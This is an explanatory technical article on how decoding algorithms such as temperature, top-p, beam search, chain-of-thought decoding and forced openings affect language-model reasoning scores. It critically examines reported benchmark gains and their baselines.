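# Alternative decoding algorithms and hidden abilities in language models

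## How text is decoded from a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. A separate procedure, the decoding algorithm, uses these probabilities to pick one piece and adds it to the text. The model then computes probabilities for the piece after that, and the process repeats until the answer is finished.

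The usual decoding algorithms either take the most probable piece of text at each step or draw one at random. Over the past few years, researchers have reported that less common algorithms get better reasoning or more accurate facts from the same model, without changing its weights (the numbers that training sets). One method starts the answer with the second or ninth most probable word instead of the most probable one. Another subtracts a weaker model's scores from those of a stronger model. When a change like that doubles a test score, the model may have had a latent ability, meaning one that it does not show under the usual decoding settings. The decoding procedure may also have contributed to the improvement itself. Telling these explanations apart requires care about how decoding works and what the test scores mean.

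Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of the field, count as decoding whatever turns a model's output probabilities into output text, and they keep it separate from retraining the model and from rewording the question. The boundary with rewording leaks a bit. (Forcing an answer to begin with "Okay" is arguably halfway between a decoding rule and a prompt.)

### From scores to probabilities

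Models read and write in tokens; a token is a word or part of a word. For each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, the network computes a raw score, called a logit. To turn the logits $z$ into probabilities, exponentiate each one and divide by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The result is the next-token distribution. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them cancels out.

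As a made-up example, suppose a model is asked, "A farmer has three pens with four sheep in each and sells five sheep. How many are left?" The correct answer is seven. Suppose also that only five tokens could start the model's answer: "12", "The", "Three", "Each" and "Okay", with logits 2.20, 1.61, 1.10, 0.69 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 20. Dividing each by 20 gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

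Once the decoding algorithm has picked a token, the network runs again with that token included, and produces a new distribution. The probability of a whole answer $w_1, \dots, w_n$ to a question $x$ is therefore a product, by the chain rule of probability:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

If "The" has probability 0.25 and "farmer" follows it with probability 0.9, the opening "The farmer" has probability 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so an early choice affects the probabilities of all later tokens. After writing "12", for example, the model has to continue a text that begins with "12".

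### The standard decoding rules

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so in the example it writes "12". Because it doesn't look ahead, it can miss a more probable sequence. If the best continuation after "12" has a probability of only 0.4, that two-token opening has a probability of 0.18, which is less than the 0.225 of "The farmer".

Beam search is a partial remedy. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by one token, and retains the most probable results. With two beams, it keeps both "12" and "The" at the first step, and "The farmer" is the most probable text after the second. Beam search works well for translation, where the input mostly determines the output, but searching for the most probable text works poorly in open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) ran beam search with 32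 beams on GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from the same year, and it produced the name of a Mexican university over and over. They also found that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one, which makes such loops hard to leave.

Plain sampling draws each token at random from the model's unaltered distribution, so the example answer starts with "12" in 45 cases out of 100 and with "Okay" in 5. By the chain rule, this produces whole answers exactly as often as the model's probabilities imply, so it is the right rule for studying the model itself, but it often produces poor text. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the "unreliable tail", thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but whose probabilities add up. Aboulalaâ (2026) estimates in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the tail holds perhaps 3% of the probability at each step.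 At 3%, a 20-token answer has a 46% chance of containing at least one implausible token, and a 500-token answer has about one chance in four million of containing none. The model then has to continue from the bad token, which might pass unnoticed in a story, but a single wrong digit is enough to spoil a calculation.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. It divides every logit by a number $T$:

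$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which favors the most probable token, while a temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which evens them out. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Truncation removes some tokens completely, which no temperature above zero does. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

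| Rule | "12" | "The" | "Three" | "Each" | "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.450 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.208 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.320 | 0.238 | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.107 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.643 | 0.357 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.263 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

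The case for top-p over top-k is that a fixed $k$ fits almost no context. After "The capital of France is", a $k$ of 10 lets in nine bad candidates, and after "The story begins with" it throws out plenty of good ones. (Yet another way to cut, the plausibility constraint, discards every token whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the top token's.)

People combine these settings, usually applying temperature first. The order can change which tokens are kept, so two papers that both report "temperature 2, top-p 0.9" may have used different decoding algorithms. In the example, the probabilities of the first four tokens add up to just under 0.9 at temperature 2, so applying top-p after temperature keeps all five tokens. Applying top-p first removes "Okay".

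### Base, instruction-tuned and RL-trained models

A base model is the product of the first and largest stage of training, in which the network learns only to predict text. Developers usually then train it on requests paired with good responses to make an instruction-tuned model. An RL-trained model has gone through reinforcement learning, in which it generates many answers to problems with known solutions, a checker scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and training makes answers like the correct ones more probable. Some researchers apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which allows a clean comparison of the model before and after.

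A base model often answers a mathematics question with a number straight away, which tends to make it less accurate. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model with 6 billion weights to write out its solutions to school problems, and it got 20.6% of them right. When they trained it to give only the answer, it got 5.2% right. Intermediate steps written before the answer are called a chain of thought. They help because, under the chain rule, the model predicts each token from the text before it, so once it has written "3 × 4 = 12", it only has to predict what follows.

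In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) speculate that a base model skips the reasoning steps because its training text consists mostly of easy questions, which skews its estimate of how hard problems are. There is firmer evidence that the first few tokens determine whether the model reasons step by step, and that the training text determines what those tokens lead to. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, gives a short answer if its response opens with a line break and "Answer", and reasons at length if it opens with a period, a blank line and "Okay". By editing the training text and retraining, they could make a different word trigger the reasoning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), too, the base model often began by computing immediately or by writing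 more of the formatting that surrounds a chat.

A base model imitates documents, and in many documents a question is followed by an answer with no working shown. Further training changes the kind of document the model produces by default. In Wang and Zhou's tests, the base version of Mistral-7B (a small open model) solved 9.9% of one set of school problems and the instruction-tuned version solved 31.2%, both with greedy decoding.

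### The benchmarks

Six test sets come up again and again in work on decoding.

- GSM8K has about 8,500 school word problems, roughly 1,000 of them for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH-500 has 500 problems from mathematics competitions, considerably harder than GSM8K.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. A year's two papers come to 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.
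- GPQA asks multiple-choice science questions at graduate level, written so that a web search is of little help. Most papers use its hardest part, called Diamond.
- HumanEval has 164 hand-written programming tasks, and a set of automatic tests decides whether each program works.
- TruthfulQA asks questions to which many people would give a popular but false answer.

### One try, many tries and a vote

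The simplest score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with one sampled answer. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

Suppose that a single try at some problem succeeds with probability $p$, and that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability $1 - p$, and all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

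If a model has probability $p = 0.02$ of solving a problem on each independent try, it has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries and a 99% chance in 256. The same model can therefore score near zero or near 100%, depending on how many tries it gets.

The formula holds for a single problem, not for a benchmark's average pass@1. Suppose a model never solves one problem and solves another in 4% of tries. The average pass@1 is 2%, as before, but the average pass@256 is 50%, because no number of tries helps with the first problem. People who study hidden ability also like the measure because at large $k$ it separates problems a model rarely solves from those it never solves.

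In practice nobody knows $p$. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval, drew $n = 200$ answers per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and asked what fraction of all possible groups of $k$ would contain at least one of them:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 correct answers out of 200, this gives 18.7% for ten tries, while the simple formula with $p = 4/200$ gives 18.3%. The simple formula is too low on average because $(1-p)^k$ curves upwards, so overestimates and underestimates of $p$ do not cancel out. They also found that the best temperature depends on $k$. For one of their models it was 0.2 for a single try and 0.8 for a hundred, since variety helps when only the best try counts.

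Pass@k depends on someone recognizing the right answer among the $k$. Chen and colleagues tested a version of their model that solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one answer per task. With 100 answers per task, and the tests themselves used to find one that worked, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. A method's way of choosing one output among several is its selection rule. Without using the tests, this rule achieved about 7 of the 40 percentage points of improvement that were possible.

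A second problem arises in mathematics, where a wrong argument can reach the right number by luck. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) rely on pass@k for their claims about what base models can already do. They read the solutions to the hardest problems their models had solved. The base model had found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for 5 of 6 on AIME, leaving aside an ambiguous case. Few of these problems were therefore solved only by luck, though the sample is tiny. Programming tasks mostly avoid the issue, because a program rarely passes a whole set of tests by accident.

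Majority vote, also called self-consistency, samples several solutions, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most frequent final answer, so it can be used without knowing the correct answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. With 40 samples per problem, it raised the GSM8K score of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. The idea is that wrong reasoning leads to many different answers while right reasoning converges on one. Majority vote is a much harder test than pass@k. A correct answer that appears in 2% of samples almost guarantees success at pass@256, but it wins a vote only if no wrong answer appears more often.

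### What a gain is measured against

Every claim that a decoding algorithm improves reasoning is a comparison, and the other side of the comparison can be weak. Wang and Zhou's paper is useful here because it has so many baselines in one place. Their own method, chain-of-thought decoding, tries ten different first tokens and keeps the answer that the model is most confident about. These are scores on GSM8K for two base models:

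| | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, k = 10 | 4.9% | |
| Sampling at temperature 0.7 | 7.5% | |
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Majority vote over 10 answers | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| The same instruction, with a majority vote | 39.4% | 85.3% |
| Chain-of-thought decoding, no instruction | 25.1% | 63.2% |

How much the new method appears to help depends on the model and the method it is compared with. On Mistral-7B, it scores five times as high as top-k sampling, two and a half times as high as greedy decoding, and 7.6 points higher than the instruction. But it scores 14 points lower than the instruction combined with a vote over ten answers, which takes about as much computing. On PaLM-2 Large, it scores 28 points higher than greedy decoding and 12 points lower than the instruction alone.

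Sampling is the easiest baseline to beat. If random draws keep picking bad tokens, any method that draws less randomly will help, and the gain may come only from reducing that randomness. Sampling becomes easier to beat as the temperature rises. In *Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models* (2026), top-p accuracy on GSM8K and GPQA falls steeply as the temperature goes from 0.5 to 2, with the larger drop on GSM8K.

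Greedy decoding has no such noise, so an improvement over it is usually more meaningful. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) compared it with the best-tuned random method on questions about images, using 27 combinations of model and test. Greedy decoding did better by more than the run-to-run variation in 24 of them.

Models that write long chains of thought can be an exception, because they tend to repeat themselves under greedy decoding or run out of room before they answer. In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), a small reasoning model scored 61.7% on a set of mathematics problems with greedy decoding and 73.3% with sampling at temperature 0.6. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, scored 12.7% with greedy decoding and 31.5% with sampling. A method that doubles the greedy score on that second model might therefore do nothing more than stop it from looping.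 The same paper tested whether unfinished responses explained the gains from reinforcement learning, which seemed to improve the reasoning model by 1 to 5.5 points. Once the experimenters forced an answer out of every response that hit the length limit, the difference shrank to between −0.9 and +1.5 points.

A one-sentence instruction to reason step by step can also improve accuracy. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) added "Let's think step by step" before the answer and kept greedy decoding. On GSM8K, the score of an OpenAI model of the day rose from 10.4% to 40.7%, though on a test of common sense it fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. A decoding algorithm that beats greedy decoding but loses to this instruction may still be interesting, since it works without telling the model to reason. But it has probably produced the same reasoning less directly.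 If it also beats the instruction when both use the same number of samples, it is doing something the instruction does not.

Even that would leave open where the improvement came from. Yue and colleagues note that picking tokens uniformly at random from the dictionary would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of tries. With a checker to recognize correct solutions, this method would get a perfect score on HumanEval, and all of the credit would belong to the checker. At the opposite extreme, greedy decoding doesn't search or choose among candidate answers, so whatever it gets right comes from the model. The decoding algorithms with impressive results fall between these extremes. They leave the weights unchanged, so the ability may have been in the model all along, but some of it may have come from the search, the selection rule, or whoever tuned the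 settings.

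## Branching over the first token: chain-of-thought decoding

Greedy decoding always starts with the most probable first token, after which a base model often gives an answer without any reasoning. Wang and Zhou noticed that starting with a less probable token sometimes leads to a worked solution. Their method, chain-of-thought decoding, therefore branches over several first tokens, and it requires no instruction to reason, worked examples or further training.

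### How the method works

1. Write the question in a bare format, "Q:" and the question, then "A:" on the next line. Without this, a base model tends to carry on writing the question.
2. Take the ten most probable first tokens of the answer, however improbable some of them are.
3. Continue each one with greedy decoding. This gives ten complete answers, called paths.
4. Find the final answer in each path and compute a confidence score from the probabilities at its tokens.
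5. Return the path with the highest score. Alternatively, add up the scores of all paths that reach the same answer, and return the answer with the largest total.

Apart from step 2, generation is ordinary greedy decoding. Forcing the branches helps because sampling rarely reaches the less probable openings. In the farmer example, plain sampling starts with "Okay" 5% of the time, so ten samples have a 40% chance of including that opening. Branching over the five possible tokens includes it every time. Wang and Zhou also tried branching later in the answer, but this usually worked less well because the model seldom recovers once a path has begun with a wrong number.

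The confidence score of path $k$ is the average gap between the two most probable tokens over the $n$ tokens of the final answer:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

Here $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest probabilities in the next-token distribution at the $t$-th token of the answer. Suppose the answer is "60", written as two tokens. If the top two probabilities are 0.40 and 0.35 at the first digit and 0.50 and 0.43 at the second, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.07, and the score is their average, 0.06. A score near 1 means the model gave almost all the probability to one token at every position in the answer.

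One of the paper's examples is a GSM8K problem about a man named Kylar, who buys 16 glasses. A glass costs $5, but every second one costs only 60% of that. Eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3 come to $64. These are the five paths that Wang and Zhou print from the base version of PaLM-2 Large, a Google model:

| Rank of first token | What the path contains | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
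| 1 | The amount alone | 60 | 0.029 |
| 2 | The number alone | 60 | 0.058 |
| 3 | One sentence giving the total | 60 | 0.058 |
| 8 | One sentence giving the total | 60 | 0.032 |
| 10 | Full price of 16 glasses, minus 40% of the price of eight | 64 | 0.994 |

A majority vote over these paths returns 60, by four to one. Choosing the path with the highest confidence score gives 64, and so does adding up the scores for each answer, since the four wrong paths total only 0.177.

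The gap in the last row is large because the text already contains "80 − 16 = 64" by the time the model states what Kylar has to pay, so the final number is easy to predict. A high score is therefore mainly a sign that the path contains some working, and the working can be wrong. In another example, the speaker has three apples, the speaker's father has two more than the speaker, and the question is how many they have together. One path from the base version of Mistral-7B was just "3+2=5", which is wrong, and it scored 0.902. Conversely, a path that correctly stated only that Nicolas Cage's birth year is even scored 0.0, while one that first gave the year, 1964, scored 0.949.

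Wang and Zhou read the top-scoring paths for 100 GSM8K questions and found a chain of thought in 88 of them. The method answered 72 of the 100 questions correctly, so at least 16 of the chosen paths contained a chain of thought but ended in a wrong answer.

### The reported gains

The GSM8K scores given earlier, 25.1% for Mistral-7B and 63.2% for PaLM-2 Large, are well above those of greedy decoding and a majority vote without an instruction. PaLM-2 Large's score is not far below the 67.8% of its instruction-tuned version. Adding up the confidence scores for each answer made little difference here (25.3% and 64.1%).

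The gains were even larger on the year parity task, which asks whether a celebrity's birth year is even or odd. The model must recall the year and then check whether it is even, so if it answers immediately it is more or less guessing. Under greedy decoding, larger versions of PaLM-2 did no better than smaller ones. With chain-of-thought decoding, PaLM-2 Large's accuracy rose from 57% to 95%. Mistral-7B's rose from 35% to 66%, though it was marked more leniently. Because Mistral-7B gets some birth years wrong, Wang and Zhou first asked it for the year and then marked its answer against the year it gave. Its result therefore measures whether it combines the two steps, not whether it knows the birth years.

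Instruction-tuned models also improved, but by less. The tuned Mistral-7B went from 31.2% to 38.2% on GSM8K, a gain of 7 points compared with 15 for the base model. On MultiArith, a set of easier arithmetic word problems, it went from 37.8% to 66.5%. Trying more first tokens also helped the tuned models less, presumably because instruction tuning had already made the openings that lead to reasoning among the most likely.

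Wang and Zhou looked for where the method stops working by giving PaLM-2 Large artificial tasks whose length they could control. In one, the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone. In another, it has to use a chain of statements about who lies to work out whether someone is lying.

| Task | Greedy | Chain-of-thought decoding |
|---|---|---|
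| Coin, 2 people | 70.0% | 94.0% |
| Coin, 3 people | 53.0% | 57.0% |
| Coin, 4 people | 48.0% | 55.0% |
| Lies, 3 statements | 76.0% | 87.0% |
| Lies, 4 statements | 58.0% | 63.0% |
| Lies, 5 statements | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Arithmetic, easiest level | 39.0% | 56.0% |
| Arithmetic, second level | 19.0% | 42.0% |
| Arithmetic, third level | 8.0% | 35.0% |
| Arithmetic, hardest level | 0.0% | 16.0% |
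| Counting objects | 36.0% | 39.2% |
| Sports Understanding | 58.8% | 58.0% |

They conclude that a correct chain of thought is easier to find when the task is simpler. The coin and lie tasks fit this: as difficulty rises, the gain drops from 24 points to 7 on the coin task and from 11 to 4 on the lie task. With about 100 yes-or-no questions per level, though, gains of 4 to 7 points could easily be chance. Arithmetic fits less well, since accuracy falls with difficulty but the gain stays between 16 and 27 points. There was no gain on Sports Understanding, which asks whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible.

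Branching led the model to write out its working but did not improve its quality. In the longer coin problems, the paths went through the flips one by one but lost track of which side was up. In arithmetic, the model often calculated from left to right, so that 6 + 8 × 3 + 5 came out as 47 instead of 35. Wang and Zhou report that correct chains appeared when the solution took one or two steps and became rare when it took three or more.

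### Finding a good path and recognizing it

The method has two parts, and either could be responsible for the gain. Branching produces ten candidates, and the confidence score is the selection rule that picks one. Wang and Zhou ran a useful test of the second part by ranking the same ten paths from PaLM-2 Large in three ways:

| | GSM8K (100 questions) | Year parity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one path | 44% | 57% |
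| Ten paths, highest total probability | 37% | 55% |
| Ten paths, highest probability per token | 51% | 57% |
| Ten paths, highest answer confidence | 72% | 95% |

Choosing the path with the highest total probability does worse than not branching, probably because each extra token multiplies a path's probability by another number below 1, which favors short answers. Correcting for length gives a 7-point gain over greedy decoding on GSM8K but no gain on year parity. Choosing by answer confidence adds another 21 points on GSM8K. A selection rule can pick a correct path only if there is one, so at least 72 of the 100 questions had a correct answer among their ten paths.

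Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GCoT-Decoding*, ran the opposite test: they kept the selection rule fixed and changed how the paths were produced. Their variant of chain-of-thought decoding spreads its ten branches further down the list of first tokens, backs up and tries again where the model's confidence dips, and adds up confidence over answers with similar meanings. It scored 21.8% on GSM8K with Gemma-7B, a small open Google model. When they replaced the branches with ten paths sampled at temperature 0.7, the score fell to 9.4%. That number is suspiciously low, since the same model scored 11.6% with one greedy answer and 17.2% with a majority vote over ten samples. Still, the drop suggests that a good selection rule does little for ordinary samples, and that forcing the first tokens makes a separate contribution.

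Luo and colleagues also found that the useful first tokens were well down the list of candidates. On 100 GSM8K questions for which the most probable first token led to a wrong answer, the second most probable led to a correct answer 8 times, the third twice, the fourth 13 times, the fifth 23 times and the tenth 44 times. Correct paths had average confidence scores of 0.62 to 0.74, against 0.09 to 0.20 for wrong paths, which explains why the selection rule could find the correct ones.

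For recalling facts, branching works but selection mostly doesn't. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 instruction-tuned models trivia questions and then forced the first token of the correct answer. For example, a model that named Sydney as the capital of Australia would be made to start with "Can". For answers of two or more tokens, forcing the correct first token fixed between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions, while forcing a random first token lowered accuracy. When the correct token was among the model's second to fifth choices, forcing it fixed about two-thirds of the errors.

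But the experimenters took that token from the answer key, and it reveals part of the answer. To find out how much this mattered, Sok and colleagues compared correct openings with wrong ones of the same type and initial probability. The models continued the correct openings with more confidence, so they did contain some of the knowledge. Searching over possible openings without the answer key still helped little, because the models were even more confident about their own wrong openings. The working in a mathematical solution raises the model's confidence in the final number, but a short factual answer has no comparable working to distinguish it from a confident mistake.

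### Choosing branches with a trained classifier

A better selection rule should help if recognizing good paths is the harder part. In *ThoughtProbe*, Wang and Xu (2025) built one from the model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes internally at each token. They trained a simple classifier on these numbers to tell worked solutions from bare answers, then used it to guide a search. The search branches over the ten most probable next tokens, extends each branch greedily, and keeps the three with the highest classifier scores. After three rounds, the model completes the surviving branches, and the method selects the answer with the largest total score.

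These are their results for Mistral-7B on GSM8K:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 11.9% |
| Majority vote over sampled answers | 17.1% |
| Chain-of-thought decoding | 25.8% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 26.2% |
| ThoughtProbe, best single branch | 27.8% |
| ThoughtProbe, scores added up by answer | 38.2% |
| ThoughtProbe's branches, majority vote | 39.2% |
| Correct answer somewhere among the branches | 85.4% |

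The search beats chain-of-thought decoding by 12 points, but it is unclear how much of that gain comes from the classifier. At the last step, counting votes does slightly better than adding up the classifier's scores, although adding up scores is ahead by about 2 points on three other sets of arithmetic problems. Any larger contribution must come from deciding which branches survive. There is some evidence for that, since using the layers of the network where the classifier is least accurate cuts the score to 13.8%. However, that version also used the poor classifier to choose the final answer, which could explain some of the drop. Pruning a tree of the same size at random would have separated the two effects.

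The 85.4% is probably the least informative number in the table. Like pass@k, it counts lucky guesses as correct, and these are likely when each problem has many branches and most answers are small whole numbers.

Mistral-7B generates the correct solutions, but ThoughtProbe picks them out partly with information from outside the model. In the first version of the paper, Wang and Xu trained the classifier to separate correct responses of more than 30 tokens from wrong ones of fewer than 30, which required the answer key for the training problems. The later version uses labels from GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model, which judged whether each response reasoned step by step. With those labels, the GSM8K score was 38.2% instead of 40.2%. Both versions trained the classifier on GSM8K's training problems.

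### The claim of intrinsic reasoning

Wang and Zhou argue that prompts carry human ideas about how to solve a problem, and that a method without prompts therefore gives a "more truthful assessment" of the reasoning a model can do by itself.

As a measurement, though, the method comes out too low on PaLM-2 Large. Instructing the model to reason step by step scored 75.1% with a single answer, 12 points more than branching. Since "Let's think step by step" adds no information about the problems, the model must already have had an ability that branching did not reveal.

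On Mistral-7B, chain-of-thought decoding beat the instruction. This is the stronger evidence for the claim, but it looks fragile, because Wang and Xu found the reverse on the same model, with 26.2% for the instruction and 25.8% for the method. Small differences in the wording around the question may be enough to change which one does better.

The two approaches also work together. When the method uses the instruction and adds up the confidence scores for each answer, it reaches 48.4% on Mistral-7B and 87.0% on PaLM-2 Large, 9.0 and 1.7 points above a majority vote with the same instruction. The confidence score can therefore still help when the model is already reasoning, although not much on the stronger model.

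Wang and Zhou respond to the comparison with prompting by arguing that a prompt may teach as well as elicit. It can break the task into parts, make the model write more tokens, or demonstrate the procedure. On the lie puzzles, the usual prompt includes worked examples that record after every statement who is telling the truth, and the model mostly copies that pattern. For Sports Understanding, the worked examples first name the athlete's sport and then check whether the action belongs to it. Without them, PaLM-2 Large responded to a sentence about a baseball player in the penalty box with "Sure, if he's playing hockey." The answer key counts that as wrong, but the response shows how the model approaches the question when it hasn't been given a procedure.

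This is a good argument against using worked examples to measure what a model can already do. It is much weaker against using a five-word instruction that contains no procedure, like the one that produced the 75.1%.

Chain-of-thought decoding also depends on human choices. Someone has to specify where the answer is, because the confidence score covers only the answer's tokens. For Mistral-7B, Wang and Zhou took the last number in the response. For PaLM-2, they appended "So the answer is", let the model continue, and looked for the same answer in the original path. They dropped mathematical paths where they found no match. They also filtered out responses that were empty, ran to the length limit, or ended in a question mark. These choices assume that there is a short answer of a known type, though they don't show the model how to solve the problem.

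Luo and colleagues found that this information matters when they compared the last-number rule with scoring the text that follows "So the answer is:". Under the second rule, accuracy on GSM8K and MultiArith often fell most of the way back to the level of greedy decoding, and accuracy on Sports Understanding dropped by 5 to 12 points. The method could also substantially reduce accuracy on questions with free-form answers. On SQuAD, a reading test, the greedy responses of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, contained the correct phrase 60.6% of the time, but this fell to 40.9% with chain-of-thought decoding. The loss was similar on a second free-form test, while on a third, which involved naming categories, accuracy changed little for two of the three models.

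### Newer models

Models that score 10% on GSM8K are now outdated, so the original results provide little evidence about current systems, but the pattern holds on somewhat later models. In tests by Luo and colleagues, chain-of-thought decoding raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.9% with greedy decoding to 36.3%, compared with 28.5% for a majority vote. On MultiArith, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 72.3%. Sports Understanding again showed no gain (51.6% and 51.0%). Luo and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own, so they had no obvious reason to favor this one.

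On models with more training after the base stage, the gains are smaller. van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, tried the method on two of them:

| | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, ten paths | MultiArith, greedy | MultiArith, ten paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 53.7% | 58.5% | 79.4% | 77.8% |
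| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 85.6% | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.0% |

The 53.7% in the first row looks suspiciously low. Training on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, should help, yet an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 of the same size gets about 88% on GSM8K. Some of the greedy answers may have been unfinished or hard to parse. If so, trying ten first tokens would partly fix a formatting problem.

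That 88% comes from *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026), which also has the best evidence on why the gains shrink. Kim and No made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct start its answers with tokens of different ranks, then let it finish each answer normally. The most probable first token had an average probability of 65% and led to a correct answer 87.7% of the time. The twentieth most probable had a probability of about 0.001% and led to a correct answer 85.4% of the time. Models from three families, with 3 to 72 billion weights, showed a similar pattern. After this kind of training, the model reasons however it starts, so branching can reveal hardly any hidden reasoning.

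Current base models may not leave much room either. In the base version of Gemma4-31B, Kim and No found that accuracy on GSM8K declines as the first token becomes less probable. This is an average over all questions, so it doesn't rule out good openings further down for the questions that greedy decoding gets wrong. But it is a long way from the older models, where the tenth token rescued 44 of 100 failures. (They didn't try to select paths by confidence, which might still be worth a few points.)

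Parts of the method have also been used in training, where the extra computation for ten paths matters less. van Niekerk and colleagues ranked the ten paths by answer confidence and trained the model to produce responses like the high-scoring ones. Their Qwen model then reached 58.6% on GSM8K with a single greedy answer, matching the accuracy it had previously needed ten paths to reach. Kim and No used only the branching. During reinforcement learning, they drew first tokens evenly from the model's top candidates so that its practice solutions would differ more. Compared with the same training without branching, this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.9% on GSM8K and from 13.3% to 20.0% on the 2024 AIME, a gain of two problems out of thirty.

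Another approach for base models uses less compute because it skips the search on each problem. In their work on cues from training data, Wang and colleagues choose one opening in advance and make the model begin its answer to every problem with it.

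## Forcing the opening words and borrowing a few later ones

When every answer starts with the same forced words, any gain has to come from how the model carries on afterwards. Wang and colleagues therefore split a response into an opening $c$ and a continuation $y$. By the chain rule, the probability of both, given a question $x$, is

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

The first factor is the probability that the model produces this opening, and the second covers everything it writes next. A model can score badly because it reasons poorly after every opening, or because it reasons well after certain openings but rarely produces them. Forcing an opening sets the first factor to 1 and doesn't change the second.

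Olmo-3-7B rarely uses its good openings. These are its results on MATH-500 when it was free to start as it liked:

| How the response opens | Share of responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Period and blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
| Period and single line break | 56% | 24.8% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

(The period completes the prompt's last sentence, which lacks one.) Weighting the three accuracies by their shares gives the model's overall score, 41.5%. Part of the gap could be because the model uses the blank line on easier problems. But on the 340 problems that drew both kinds of response, responses with the blank line were correct 47 percentage points more often than the others.

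### Finding an opening without an answer key

The search for a good opening takes four steps:

1. Use beam search to find openings of one or two tokens that the model is already likely to write, averaging over 100 practice problems. Keep the 20 most probable.
2. For each opening, sample 16 responses to each of 30 practice problems and extract the final answers.
3. Measure how much the 16 answers to each problem disagree.
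4. Pick the opening with the least disagreement on average, and use it for every problem and benchmark.

The measure of disagreement is entropy. If a share $p(a)$ of the 16 responses gives the answer $a$, then

$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a)$$

This is 0 bits when all 16 answers agree, 1 bit when they split evenly between two answers, and 4 bits when they all differ. Missing answers all count as the same answer, so an opening that stopped the model from answering would look like perfect agreement. The search therefore discards any opening that raises the rate of missing answers by more than 10 percentage points, though none did.

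For Olmo-3-7B, the search picked a period, a blank line and "Okay", which cut the entropy from 1.46 bits to 0.44. For Qwen3-14B, a larger base model from Alibaba, it picked "Alright" and a comma. As in a majority vote, agreement is only a rough guide to correctness, so Wang and colleagues measured Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 with each of 500 openings. The selected opening came eighth, 1.1 points behind the best.

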